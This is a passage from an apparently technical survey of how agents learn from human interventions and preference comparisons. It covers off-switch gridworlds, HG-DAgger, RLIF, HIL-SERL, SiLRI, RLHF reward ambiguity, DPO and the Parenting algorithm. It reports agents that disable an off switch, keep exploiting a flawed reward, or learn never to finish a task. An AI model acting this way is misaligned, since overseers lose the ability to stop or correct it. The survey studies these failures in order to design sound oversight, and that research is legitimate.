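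Safe interruptibility is also narrower than what people now usually mean by interruptibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls the agent cannot tamper with. Choosing a suitable learning rule removes one incentive to interfere with those controls, but does not provide them.

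Sometimes an agent should take changes to its actions into account. For example, a robot with an unreliable motor should choose a route that does not depend on that motor. Langlois and Everitt tested both situations in gridworlds based on those of Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first disabled the off switch. In the other, the agent could get a small reward by walking over a bottle of whisky, after which a random action replaced its choice 90% of the time.

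| Learning rule | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No rule did well in both worlds, because each rule either counted all changes to the agent's actions or ignored them all. The virtual Sarsa result is less certain than the others, since individual runs in the off-switch world alternated between the two behaviours. An agent without a programmed reward may avoid the problem. Frye and Feige trained one on a person's preferences, and it never disabled the interruption in 100 trials.

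A designer can get both results by recording different actions. For the overseer's interruptions, the system records the executed action, so Q-learning ignores the replacement. For the whisky, it records the action the agent chose, so Q-learning treats the random movements as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works when the change to the action depends only on what the policy would do in the current state.

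Langlois and Everitt also tested a task with a flaw in its reward rule. A supervisor simulated each agent's policy and stopped the agent in the real task if the simulated policy exploited the flaw. Doing the real task properly earned 2 points. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept stopping them and they earned about −3. Empirical Sarsa chose a task without oversight and earned about 1. Evolution strategies earned the most, but their good behaviour in simulation did not carry over to the real task.

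All 100 runs of each algorithm gave the same result. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring agents are preferable because their behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward rule is wrong. An agent that ignores interventions will keep proposing a forbidden action as long as the reward favours that action, so someone must keep blocking it, correct the reward or add a penalty.

The proofs cover only small worlds where the agent can store every action value in a table, and they leave out policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly. Langlois and Everitt tried one policy-gradient method, which behaved unlike any of the other rules, and they left the explanation to later work.

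### Copying the corrections: HG-DAgger

HG-DAgger trains an agent to imitate the overseer's corrections and uses no reward. It is based on DAgger, in which an expert says what to do in the states the learner visits, while control may switch at random between expert and learner. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that random switching makes people steer worse because the vehicle seems to respond late.

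In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the overseer takes over when the agent puts the vehicle in an unsafe state and keeps control until it is safe again. The system stores the agent's observations and the overseer's actions during these recoveries, adds them to the earlier demonstrations and retrains the policy by supervised learning. It discards what the agent did before the takeover, so the agent learns how to recover from unsafe states but gets no direct signal about the mistakes that led to them.

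Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where a car had to weave between stationary vehicles. Each policy began with 10,000 labelled actions from a human driver and gained up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. The researchers then tested the policies in a real car with simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and stayed on the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the plain imitation policy had one collision and left the road six times. With only five obstacle layouts, these differences could be due to chance.

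The takeovers also help predict where the policy will fail. HG-DAgger trains several networks, measures how much their outputs disagree, and sets a warning threshold at the average disagreement during the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, the trained policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre starting from states above this threshold as from states below it.

HG-DAgger gives the agent no means of surpassing its overseer, because it treats the overseer's action as correct even when a better one exists.

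### Treating an intervention as a penalty: RLIF

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, if a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, an agent that copies the driver learns to brake hard, when it would do better to avoid getting so close.

RLIF, or Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback, gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step, and needs no other reward. The overseer can control the robot for a few steps before handing it back to the agent, and the system keeps the data from both. An off-policy algorithm then trains the agent to maximise the reward, so it learns to avoid interventions.

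RLIF therefore deliberately includes interventions in the reward, and it works only if people intervene because of bad behaviour. It would teach the warehouse robot to stay indoors, since it gives the same reward whether a person intervenes to correct a mistake or because of the weather.

In their simulations, Luo and colleagues separated how well an overseer acts from how well it judges. The simulated overseer had its own policy, which could be poor, and a separate set of action values, Q_ref, for judging the agent. It intervened with a probability of about 0.95 when

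Q_ref(s, overseer's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ

and with a probability of about 0.05 otherwise. The margin δ is the size of mistake that the overseer tolerates. The table gives results for the weakest overseer in each task, where 100 is the score of a good reference policy.

| Task | Overseer's own score | RLIF, overseer judges by Q_ref | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
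| Rotating a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF agents performed much better than these overseers. Much of the gain came from when the overseers intervened, since intervening at random times gave much worse results. Performance also fell when the researchers made Q_ref less accurate. An agent can therefore become better than its overseer at the task, but it still depends on the overseer's ability to recognise mistakes.

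*RLIF* also supports this point with theory, by bounding how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. For imitation, the bound includes the overseer's own shortfall, while for RLIF it includes the smaller of that shortfall and the shortfall of the policy behind Q_ref. Suppose the best policy scores 100, the overseer's actions score 20 and the policy behind Q_ref scores 90. This part of the bound is then 80 for imitation and 10 for RLIF. Both bounds also include the same kind of error term, which grows with δ. These are worst-case bounds, so they do not show that RLIF will do better on every task.

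RLIF also worked with a human overseer. A robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded every time after six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds.

People's corrections are less reliable than those of the simulated overseers. *Q-OIL* (2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, which suggests that their timing is informative. But their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. Copying every correction would therefore often replace the robot's action with one that was no better.

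### Adding corrections to the agent's experience: HIL-SERL

HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning) uses corrections as examples but judges them by a task reward. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the system, and *Science Robotics* published it in 2025. Training works as follows:

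1. People record about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which train a classifier to recognise when the robot has finished the task. The robot receives a reward only then.
2. They give 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration *buffer*, a store of experience that the algorithm can reuse.
3. The robot practises, and a person takes over with a 3D mouse when necessary. The person's actions go into both the demonstration buffer and a second buffer for practice. The robot's own actions go only into the second.
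4. The learner takes half of each training batch from each buffer and updates its action values and policy.

The learner sees corrections more often because they are placed in both buffers. *BEE* (2026), a later robot-learning system that uses the same two buffers, states the crediting rule that the human correction becomes the executed action. There is no reward or penalty for the intervention itself. HIL-SERL estimates the value of the next state using actions from the agent's current policy, as virtual Sarsa does. Langlois and Everitt's analysis therefore suggests that it should learn to act as if nobody would intervene, although their proofs do not cover neural networks.

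In practice, interventions can still distort what the network learns. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task for the robot, because doing so makes the value estimates too high, especially early on, and can destabilise training.

The tasks included inserting computer memory, assembling furniture and fitting a flexible belt around pulleys. HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every task, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, though the belt took six hours. Imitation policies averaged 49.7%, and most of them were trained with HG-DAgger on the same number of practice runs and a similar number of interventions. They succeeded in 29% of memory insertions and 2% of belt assemblies. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation, because discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one.

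Corrections mattered most on tasks that required constant adjustment. When the researchers removed corrections but supplied 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20, success fell to 48% on memory insertion and to zero on a car dashboard task, but stayed at 100% on flipping an object in a pan. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot failed at all three tasks.

HIL-SERL can outperform the person overseeing it because the reward lets it find better actions than those it was shown. Luo and colleagues report that it was faster than humans on almost all the tasks, although their main comparison is with imitation policies, not with people doing the same work. According to *OHP-RL*, such systems still use interventions mainly as extra experience. Unlike RLIF, they do not learn directly from a person's decision to intervene.

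### Allowing for imperfect corrections: SiLRI

*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) describes copying interventions as stable but conservative. An agent that only seeks the highest estimated value may choose actions unlike any in its data, and its estimates for such actions are often too high. SiLRI (state-wise Lagrangian reinforcement learning from suboptimal interventions) shifts between the two approaches according to how consistently people act in each state.

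Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, give the example of a robot that hangs a decorative knot on a hook. People pick up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements vary more when the task demands precision. Consistent actions are a useful guide for the robot, but variation suggests that people are unsure what to do.

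SiLRI fits a model to the demonstrations and corrections. For each state s, the model gives the average human action, β(s), and its spread, σ(s). The robot's action π(s) should stay within a certain distance of β(s), and the limit is wider where the spread is larger. A separate network learns a weight λ(s), called a Lagrange multiplier, for enforcing this limit. The policy then minimises

[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) ‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (λ(s) + 1)

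The first term favours actions with high estimated value and the second favours actions close to the human average. The weight on the second term rises when the squared distance exceeds 6σ(s) + 0.1 and falls when it is below that. This threshold is 0.22 when the spread σ(s) is 0.02, and 0.7 when the spread is 0.1. Early in training the average weight rose above 1, so imitation outweighed estimated value. It later settled at about 0.3, which gives imitation 23% of the total weight.

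Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two kinds of robot arm. They report that it reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. In one test, they ran the trained policies 15 times per task, first under normal conditions and then while moving the objects during the attempt. The table gives the success rate under each condition.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI |
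|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93% → 7% | 93% → 33% | 100% → 93% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 53% → 27% | 27% → 20% | 67% → 47% |
| Hanging the knot | 53% → 27% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 53% |
| Picking up a spoon | 87% → 27% | 47% → 27% | 87% → 80% |

HIL-SERL did much worse in Zhao and colleagues' experiments than in its own paper. Zhao and colleagues let the robot rotate freely and moved objects by up to 30 centimetres along each axis, compared with a range they put at under 10 centimetres in earlier work. Training lasted no more than 65 minutes. In these larger spaces, HG-DAgger was the best method for the first ten minutes, but it later got worse on tasks where people made poor corrections. On the knot task, HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% during training, while SiLRI's stayed at 100%.

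Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts of SiLRI separately on the bin task. Without imitation, learning took about 13 minutes longer. With a fixed weight of 0.5, the robot learned quickly but got worse as more imperfect corrections arrived, which supports letting the weight change. On the block task, with one skilled and one unskilled operator, SiLRI averaged about 74% success and HG-DAgger 63%, and HG-DAgger's results varied more. Two operators are too few to show how the methods would perform with people in general.

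SiLRI can perform tasks faster than its overseer. It closed the bin and inserted a USB plug in fewer steps than the people who had demonstrated these tasks, but it learns much more slowly than they do. An unskilled operator can usually hang the knot after a few minutes of practice, while the robot needed at least an hour.

More recent systems also account for imperfect corrections. *BEE* models how a person would correct each proposed action and restricts the policy more tightly where corrections agree. *ROVE* (2026) assumes that interventions on humanoid robots vary in quality, because these robots are hard to operate remotely. *ReF-HIL* (2026) still uses HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and SiLRI as its three baselines.

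### Intervening to teach or to prevent harm

The best time to intervene to help an agent learn may be too late to keep it safe. Luo and colleagues found that HIL-SERL improved faster when people made specific corrections and otherwise left the robot to explore. Zhao and colleagues based a procedure for their operators on a similar observation. The operator completes the first three to five attempts, then lets the robot continue even after a serious deviation. If the robot deviates in the same place twice, the operator steps in earlier on the next attempt. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again.

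This procedure is reasonable because limits on the arm's movement keep the robot safe while it makes mistakes. The overseer in Human Intervention RL had no such protection and had to block every catastrophic action, including the first. A system that needs both kinds of intervention could use a filter or physical limits to prevent harm, so the person can choose the corrections that teach the agent most.

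## How do comparisons of recorded behaviour become a training signal?

Comparisons can train an agent in two ways. In the first, supervised learning fits a reward model to the overseer's choices, and the agent then learns to maximise that model's scores. In the second, the choices train the policy directly, without a reward model. Both methods require the designer to make an assumption about what the overseer was judging, and if it is wrong, the agent can end up being rewarded for never finishing its task.

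### The loop of clips, comparisons and training

The method of Christiano and colleagues uses two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates its policy to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or says that they can't tell. The program discards the pairs that people can't judge.
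3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model scores single steps, while the person judges whole clips. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices, connects the two. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over each clip. The probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

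Suppose the rewards add up to 2 in the first clip and 1 in the second. The formula gives a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%, that the person prefers the first clip. Only the difference between the totals matters, so a difference of 0 always gives 50% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess players' Elo ratings are used in much the same way, to predict the winner of a game from the difference between the two ratings.

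Training adjusts the rewards to make the person's choices more probable. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the chosen clip. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so an unexpected answer changes the model more. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip and moves their total rewards closer together.

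People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is far better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that each answer has a 10% chance of being random, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps the prediction at 95%. Without this allowance, one slip on an obvious pair would produce a very large loss and distort the rewards.

To choose the clips, the program trains three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. It considers ten times as many pairs as it will show and picks those on which the three models disagree most. Disagreement is only a rough guide to which answers would be most informative, and in some tasks this method worked worse than choosing pairs at random. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips of the untrained agent, collected at the start. After that, the program kept requesting comparisons throughout training, at a decreasing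 rate.

### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward from the agent and gave contractors a short description of each task. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also replaced the contractors with a program that always picked the clip with more true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient.

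With 1,400 of the program's answers, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, possibly because the reward model also rewards behaviour that usually leads to reward, so the agent gets useful feedback sooner. On a four-legged robot called Ant, training on people's answers worked better than training on the program's because people were instructed to prefer a robot standing upright.

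The seven Atari games were harder, and results varied among them. Contractors made 5,500 comparisons per game. With the program's answers, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in Pong and BeamRider, learned more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and did not match it in Space Invaders and Breakout. Human answers usually gave similar or slightly worse results than the program's. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback did not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences are not reliable.

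The method also worked for behaviours that had no reward rule. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. By 2017, human time no longer cost much more than computing time in these tasks. About 5,000 comparisons cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model was trained only on early play and learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept the ball in play by repeating the same shots endlessly. Comparing single frames instead of clips also worked much worse. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest clips that people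 could judge without spending most of their time working out what was happening.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested whether comparisons are better than scores by training the reward model on each clip's true total reward instead of on choices between clips. In the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely. In the Atari games, where the algorithm reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither was consistently better.

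### Why equal-length clips leave the rewards ambiguous

Comparisons of equally long clips give information about differences in total reward, but not about the overall level of the rewards. If a designer subtracts 1 from the reward for every step, the totals for two 25-step clips both fall by 25. The difference between them stays the same, and so does every probability in the Bradley-Terry formula, so no number of these comparisons can show which version of the rewards is right.

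However, the agent's behaviour can depend on the version, because whole episodes may differ in length. Frye and Feige show this with the gridworld in which the agent can push a box irreversibly into a corner. Suppose the reward model gives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for the irreversible push and 0 otherwise. The unsafe path takes five steps and scores 0. The safe path takes seven steps and scores +1, so the agent learns the safe path.

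If we subtract c from every step, the unsafe path scores 0 − 5c and the safe path scores 1 − 7c. The unsafe path scores higher when −5c > 1 − 7c, which means c > 0.5.

| Subtracted per step | Unsafe path, 5 steps | Safe path, 7 steps | Path the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | Safe |
| 0.4 | −2.0 | −1.8 | Safe |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | Either |
| 0.6 | −3.0 | −3.2 | Unsafe |
| 1 | −5 | −6 | Unsafe |

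Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If a designer adds 2 to the reward at every step, the agent gains 1 point per step instead, so the best policy is to never reach the goal.

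Episodes of fixed length avoid both problems. Suppose every episode in the box world lasts ten steps, and the agent waits at the goal after it arrives. The shift now applies to the waiting steps too, so the paths score 0 − 10c and 1 − 10c, and the safe path scores 1 higher whatever c is. Christiano and colleagues set up their experiments this way. When a simulated robot fell over, they gave it a penalty and let the episode continue, and in Atari they hid the end of each game from the agent. They explained that an early ending gives the agent a hint about the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that the shift problem is another reason fixed lengths are so common in this research.

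Many real tasks end when the agent completes them. A designer can then fix the average reward at a chosen value, and Christiano and colleagues set theirs to zero. But the right average differs from task to task. Frye and Feige object that a designer would have to find it by trial and error, and that the agent would behave unsafely during the search.

Another fix is to let clips continue past the end of an episode and set the reward for the extra steps to 0. If one three-step clip has three real steps and the other has only one, subtracting c from the reward for each real step changes the difference between the clips' total rewards by 2c, so the comparisons now contain some information about the reward's overall level. Without a fix of some kind, the usual method performed "catastrophically poorly" in the gridworlds of Knox and colleagues.

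### What do people judge when they compare clips?

The 2017 method assumes that people judge each clip by its total reward, which is called the *return* model of preference. Suppose again that the agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips score −2, so the return model predicts that people will choose between them at random, although most people would surely prefer the first.

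Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones available:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

The stars mark values under the best possible policy, so each term is the negative of the action's advantage under that policy. The two steps towards the goal have no regret. Each step away has a regret of 2, one point for the step itself and one for the step needed to undo it, so the second clip has a regret of 4. Replacing total reward with negative regret in the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% chance that the person prefers the first clip.

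A third model, *change in expected return*, scores a clip by its reward plus the value of its final state minus the value of its first state. It makes the same predictions as regret except when chance affects the outcome, as when somebody buys a lottery ticket and wins.

| Model | What it assumes people judge | Two steps towards the goal or two steps away? | Buying a winning ticket or not buying one? |
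|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Reward inside the clip | No preference | Buying |
| Change in expected return | Reward plus the change in the agent's prospects | Towards | Buying |
| Regret | Quality of the decisions | Towards | Not buying |

Frye and Feige assume that the overseer judges behaviour by its advantage over the overseer's own safe policy, instead of the best possible one. This can reverse which of two actions the overseer prefers. In the grid of two rows and four columns, with the start and goal in the top corners, an overseer who always takes the route along the bottom row would rather step down from the start than bump into the left edge. An overseer who judges by the best policy, which follows the top row, prefers the bump because it wastes one step, while stepping down wastes two. Frye and Feige tested their assumption only with a program that calculated the advantages exactly,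 and they call for experiments with real people.

The best evidence on how people compare behaviour comes from a delivery game that Knox and colleagues built. Players drive a van across a ten-by-ten grid. They lose points for each move, gain 50 for reaching the destination and lose 50 for hitting a sheep. The researchers taught people the rules, with points expressed as dollars, and let them play before asking them to compare short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

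On held-out answers, random guessing gave a prediction loss of 0.69, the return model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in return, people also tended to favour the clip that improved the van's prospects more, which the return model cannot explain.

The regret model is clearly better, but it is still a weak predictor. Its loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving every actual answer a probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the return model. The researchers designed the game so that people could recognise bad driving but would struggle to find the best route, which makes regret hard to judge.

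The regret model's advantage also shrinks with more data. It led to near-optimal driving more often than the return model when there were fewer than about 100 comparisons, but both models always did with about 180 or more. The researchers had collected some of these comparisons specifically to help the return model, which did worse than random driving without them.

People's judgements also depend on their instructions. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only by events they saw in the clip, and to treat a clip that began after the agent's death as average play. These instructions probably pushed the contractors towards judging by return. The 2017 results may therefore fit the return model better than untrained people's choices would.

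Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways to make people's judgements fit a chosen preference model without changing what they wanted from the task. Showing people the return or regret of each clip brought their answers close to the chosen model, but this requires knowing the reward in advance. Training people to follow a model also worked well in the original task, but for one of the models, their answers no longer followed it in a new task, possibly because of fatigue. Rewording the question takes the least effort, but it had a significant effect only for some models in some settings.

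### What happens when the learner assumes the wrong model?

Suppose people judge by regret, but the algorithm assumes they judge by return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the fitted function then approximates the advantage function of the best policy. The algorithm uses this function as a reward and adds it up over many steps, although each value already includes the effect on future rewards.

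If the function were exact, this would do no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage, so an agent that maximises the sum of advantages still chooses the best actions, whatever discount it uses. It also learns faster, because the advantage of each action immediately shows whether that action was a mistake. Knox and colleagues think this explains why the return model has worked so well in practice.

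Real estimates contain errors, and these can add up as the agent acts. Suppose the learned function gives +0.1 to each of two moves that take the agent back and forth between two cells. After 100 moves the agent has collected 10 points, while finishing the task correctly would add 0, so it never finishes. If every loop has a negative total instead, the agent ends the episode as soon as it can, even in a task it should continue for as long as possible.

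Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small gridworlds. They compared an agent that used the function as a reward with one that took the action with the highest value in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better, and in the other two, both agents were close to optimal. Letting clips run past the end of the episode brought the highest value in each state closer to 0 but did not remove the bias.

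The mistake is therefore often harmless, and a designer may not notice it in testing. But an agent that arbitrarily prefers to prolong or end its task has learned something that no overseer expressed.

### Training the policy without a reward model

If people judge by regret, their comparisons already contain information about which action is best in each state. An algorithm could learn the advantages and choose the highest, but the estimates it learns may not be the advantages of any possible reward function. *Contrastive preference learning* avoids this by expressing the advantages through the policy. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the agent for varied actions as well as for success. A number α sets how much variety counts. In this setting, the best policy satisfies

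A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s)

Since the policy determines the advantages, the algorithm can put the policy straight into the preference formula. Without discounting, the formula becomes

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(α L₁) / [exp(α L₁) + exp(α L₂)]

Here L₁ and L₂ are the sums of log π(a|s) over each clip. Suppose α is 1 and each clip has two steps. The policy gives the actions in the first clip probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.30. It gives the actions in the second clip probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.10. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. If the person prefers it, training makes its actions more probable relative to the actions in the second. The Parenting algorithm uses a similar ratio, but only for the first action of each clip.

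This also removes the shift problem. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1 in every state, and adding a constant to all their logarithms would change that sum. Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons from people who judge by regret, the method finds the best policy for the reward those people have in mind.

The method was tested on simulated robot manipulation with camera images, where the policy was trained first by imitation and then on preferences. It matched methods based on reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times faster and was four times as parameter-efficient. With denser comparison data, it beat those methods on five of six tasks.

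*Direct preference optimisation*, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, also trains the policy on comparisons. It starts from a reference model, π_ref, and looks for a policy that earns a high reward without moving too far from that model. A number β sets the cost of moving away. For a prompt x and a response y, the best policy under this goal satisfies

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + C(x)

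The term C(x) depends only on the prompt. People compare two responses to the same prompt, so C(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula and the algorithm never has to calculate it. The formula then predicts people's preference from how much more or less probable each response has become since training began.

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other. If β is 1, the policy assigns the recorded preference a probability of 80%. If β is 0.1, that probability is only 53%, so the loss keeps pushing the policy further from the reference model. Direct preference optimisation treats a whole response as a single action, whereas contrastive preference learning compares sequences of many actions.

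Both methods need only supervised learning. The agent does not have to try dangerous actions to find a high reward, and it has no separate reward model to exploit. But the comparisons cover only the actions in the clips. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that, with limited data, many policies can fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has judged. They provide versions of their method that keep the policy closer to the recorded behaviour.

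A reward model can score behaviour that no person has seen, so the robot of Christiano and colleagues could practise its backflip many times using 900 answers. Knox and colleagues add that a reward function may still apply when the environment changes, and that an agent with one can keep learning from the long-term results of its actions. However, training with a reward model takes longer and is less stable, and the agent may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Direct training therefore suits a large and varied set of recordings, while a reward model is more useful when the agent has to discover behaviour that the recordings do not contain.

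### Getting more information from each answer

Comparing clips two at a time is slow, and the person has no say in which clips to compare. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that arranges all the recent clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviour close together. The user selects two groups, removes any clips that don't belong and says which group is better. If the groups contain five and three clips, the program turns this answer into five pairs, so that every clip appears at least once. The researchers also tried using every possible pair (15 in this example), but the agents often got stuck with mediocre policies.

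Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning trained a simulated hopping robot to move forward, spending 21 minutes giving feedback with each interface. The group interface produced 86.7% more preferences than ordinary pairs did, and 10.8% of them were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. Agents trained with the group interface earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained with pairs, and did better in seven of the ten sessions. With so few people, the difference in reward was not statistically significant. Participants also found the group interface more mentally demanding.

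Tests with simulated users on six tasks showed a larger improvement of 69% in final reward, but these users chose groups by looking at the true rewards, which real people cannot see. Much of the gain may also come from the number of pairs, since simulated users supplied 690 on average with the group interface and 400 when comparing single pairs. With the same number of pairs, the group interface still scored higher on average, but the difference was no longer significant.

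People can also say why they prefer a clip. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot's behaviour, with each choice tagged with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". Their reward model learns to predict both the choice and the tags. The robot maximises its ordinary task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned human reward.

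The researchers also tested *regularisation*, a penalty on learned rewards that are large or change abruptly from step to step. Three annotators then chose between paths from different policies without knowing which policy had produced each path. The table shows how often they preferred each policy's path and how often the robot reached its goal without a collision.

| Reward model trained on | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.2 | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 |
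|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 33.1% | 23.1% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 65.4% | 66.6% | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Comparisons with regularisation | 68.3% | 81.8% | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Comparisons and reasons with regularisation | 67.2% | 80.0% | 78.3% | 73.3% |

Reasons helped a great deal when the researchers added nothing else. But regularisation did at least as well without extra information from people, and adding reasons to it brought no consistent improvement. The shift problem may explain this. The robot's episodes end when it arrives or crashes, so the level of the rewards matters, and a penalty on large rewards keeps that level close to zero. Nayak and colleagues also argue that the tags make the learned reward easier to interpret, but they measured only the resulting policies' performance.

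## How can one agent learn from guidance, comparisons and a model of the overseer together?

An agent can learn from several kinds of human input at once if it stores every answer in the same form and trains a single policy on all of them, as Frye and Feige's Parenting algorithm does. The agent asks for guidance in unfamiliar places, asks for comparisons of its recorded clips elsewhere, and learns to predict which action the overseer would prefer. In a small test world, the agent died less than once on average during training, compared with about 2,300 times under ordinary reinforcement learning. But the overseer in these experiments was a program with perfect judgement, and some of the results are due more to that program than to the algorithm.

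### One loop with two kinds of question

At each time step the agent goes through the following loop:

1. It looks at its *local state*, which in a gridworld means the four neighbouring cells, and counts the guidance queries it has already made in that local state. This count, f, is its familiarity with the place.
2. With probability p^f it pauses and asks for guidance. It draws two different actions from its policy and asks which one the overseer prefers. The overseer can pick one, answer "either", or answer "neither", which makes the agent draw again. The agent then carries out the chosen action and stores the answer.
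3. If it does not ask, it acts on its own, and with a probability of 10% it starts recording a clip.
4. After an unguided action, with a probability of 5%, it looks for two recorded clips that start in the same state with different actions. If it finds a pair, it asks the overseer to compare them. One clip starts with the action the policy rates highest and the other with an alternative.
5. It updates its policy on the stored answers.

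In a new local state f is 0, and p⁰ is 1, so the agent always asks. If p is 0.5, it asks on half of its visits after one answer, on a quarter after two, and on fewer than one in a thousand after ten. If p is 0.99, it still asks on 90% of its visits after ten answers, and needs 69 answers before the chance falls to half. A designer can therefore make the agent more or less cautious by changing p. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) uses a different rule. Its robot also offers a person two actions during a run, but only when it estimates that the answer would improve its performance enough.

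Places with the same four neighbours share a count, so the agent asks fewer questions. But the count does not show which actions the overseer has judged. Suppose the agent is standing to the right of water and asks whether to go up or down. The count rises by one, although the overseer has not told the agent anything about going left.

Parenting also depends on the agent to start every exchange. Unlike the overseer in Human Intervention RL, the Parenting overseer can prevent harm only when the agent asks.

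### How an answer changes the policy

Both kinds of answer go into the same loss function. Let a₀ and a₁ be the first actions of two clips that start in state s. A guidance answer counts as a comparison of two clips with one action each. The policy predicts that the overseer prefers a₁ with probability

P(a₁ ≻ a₀) = π(a₁|s) / [π(a₀|s) + π(a₁|s)]

The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer, with ties split equally.

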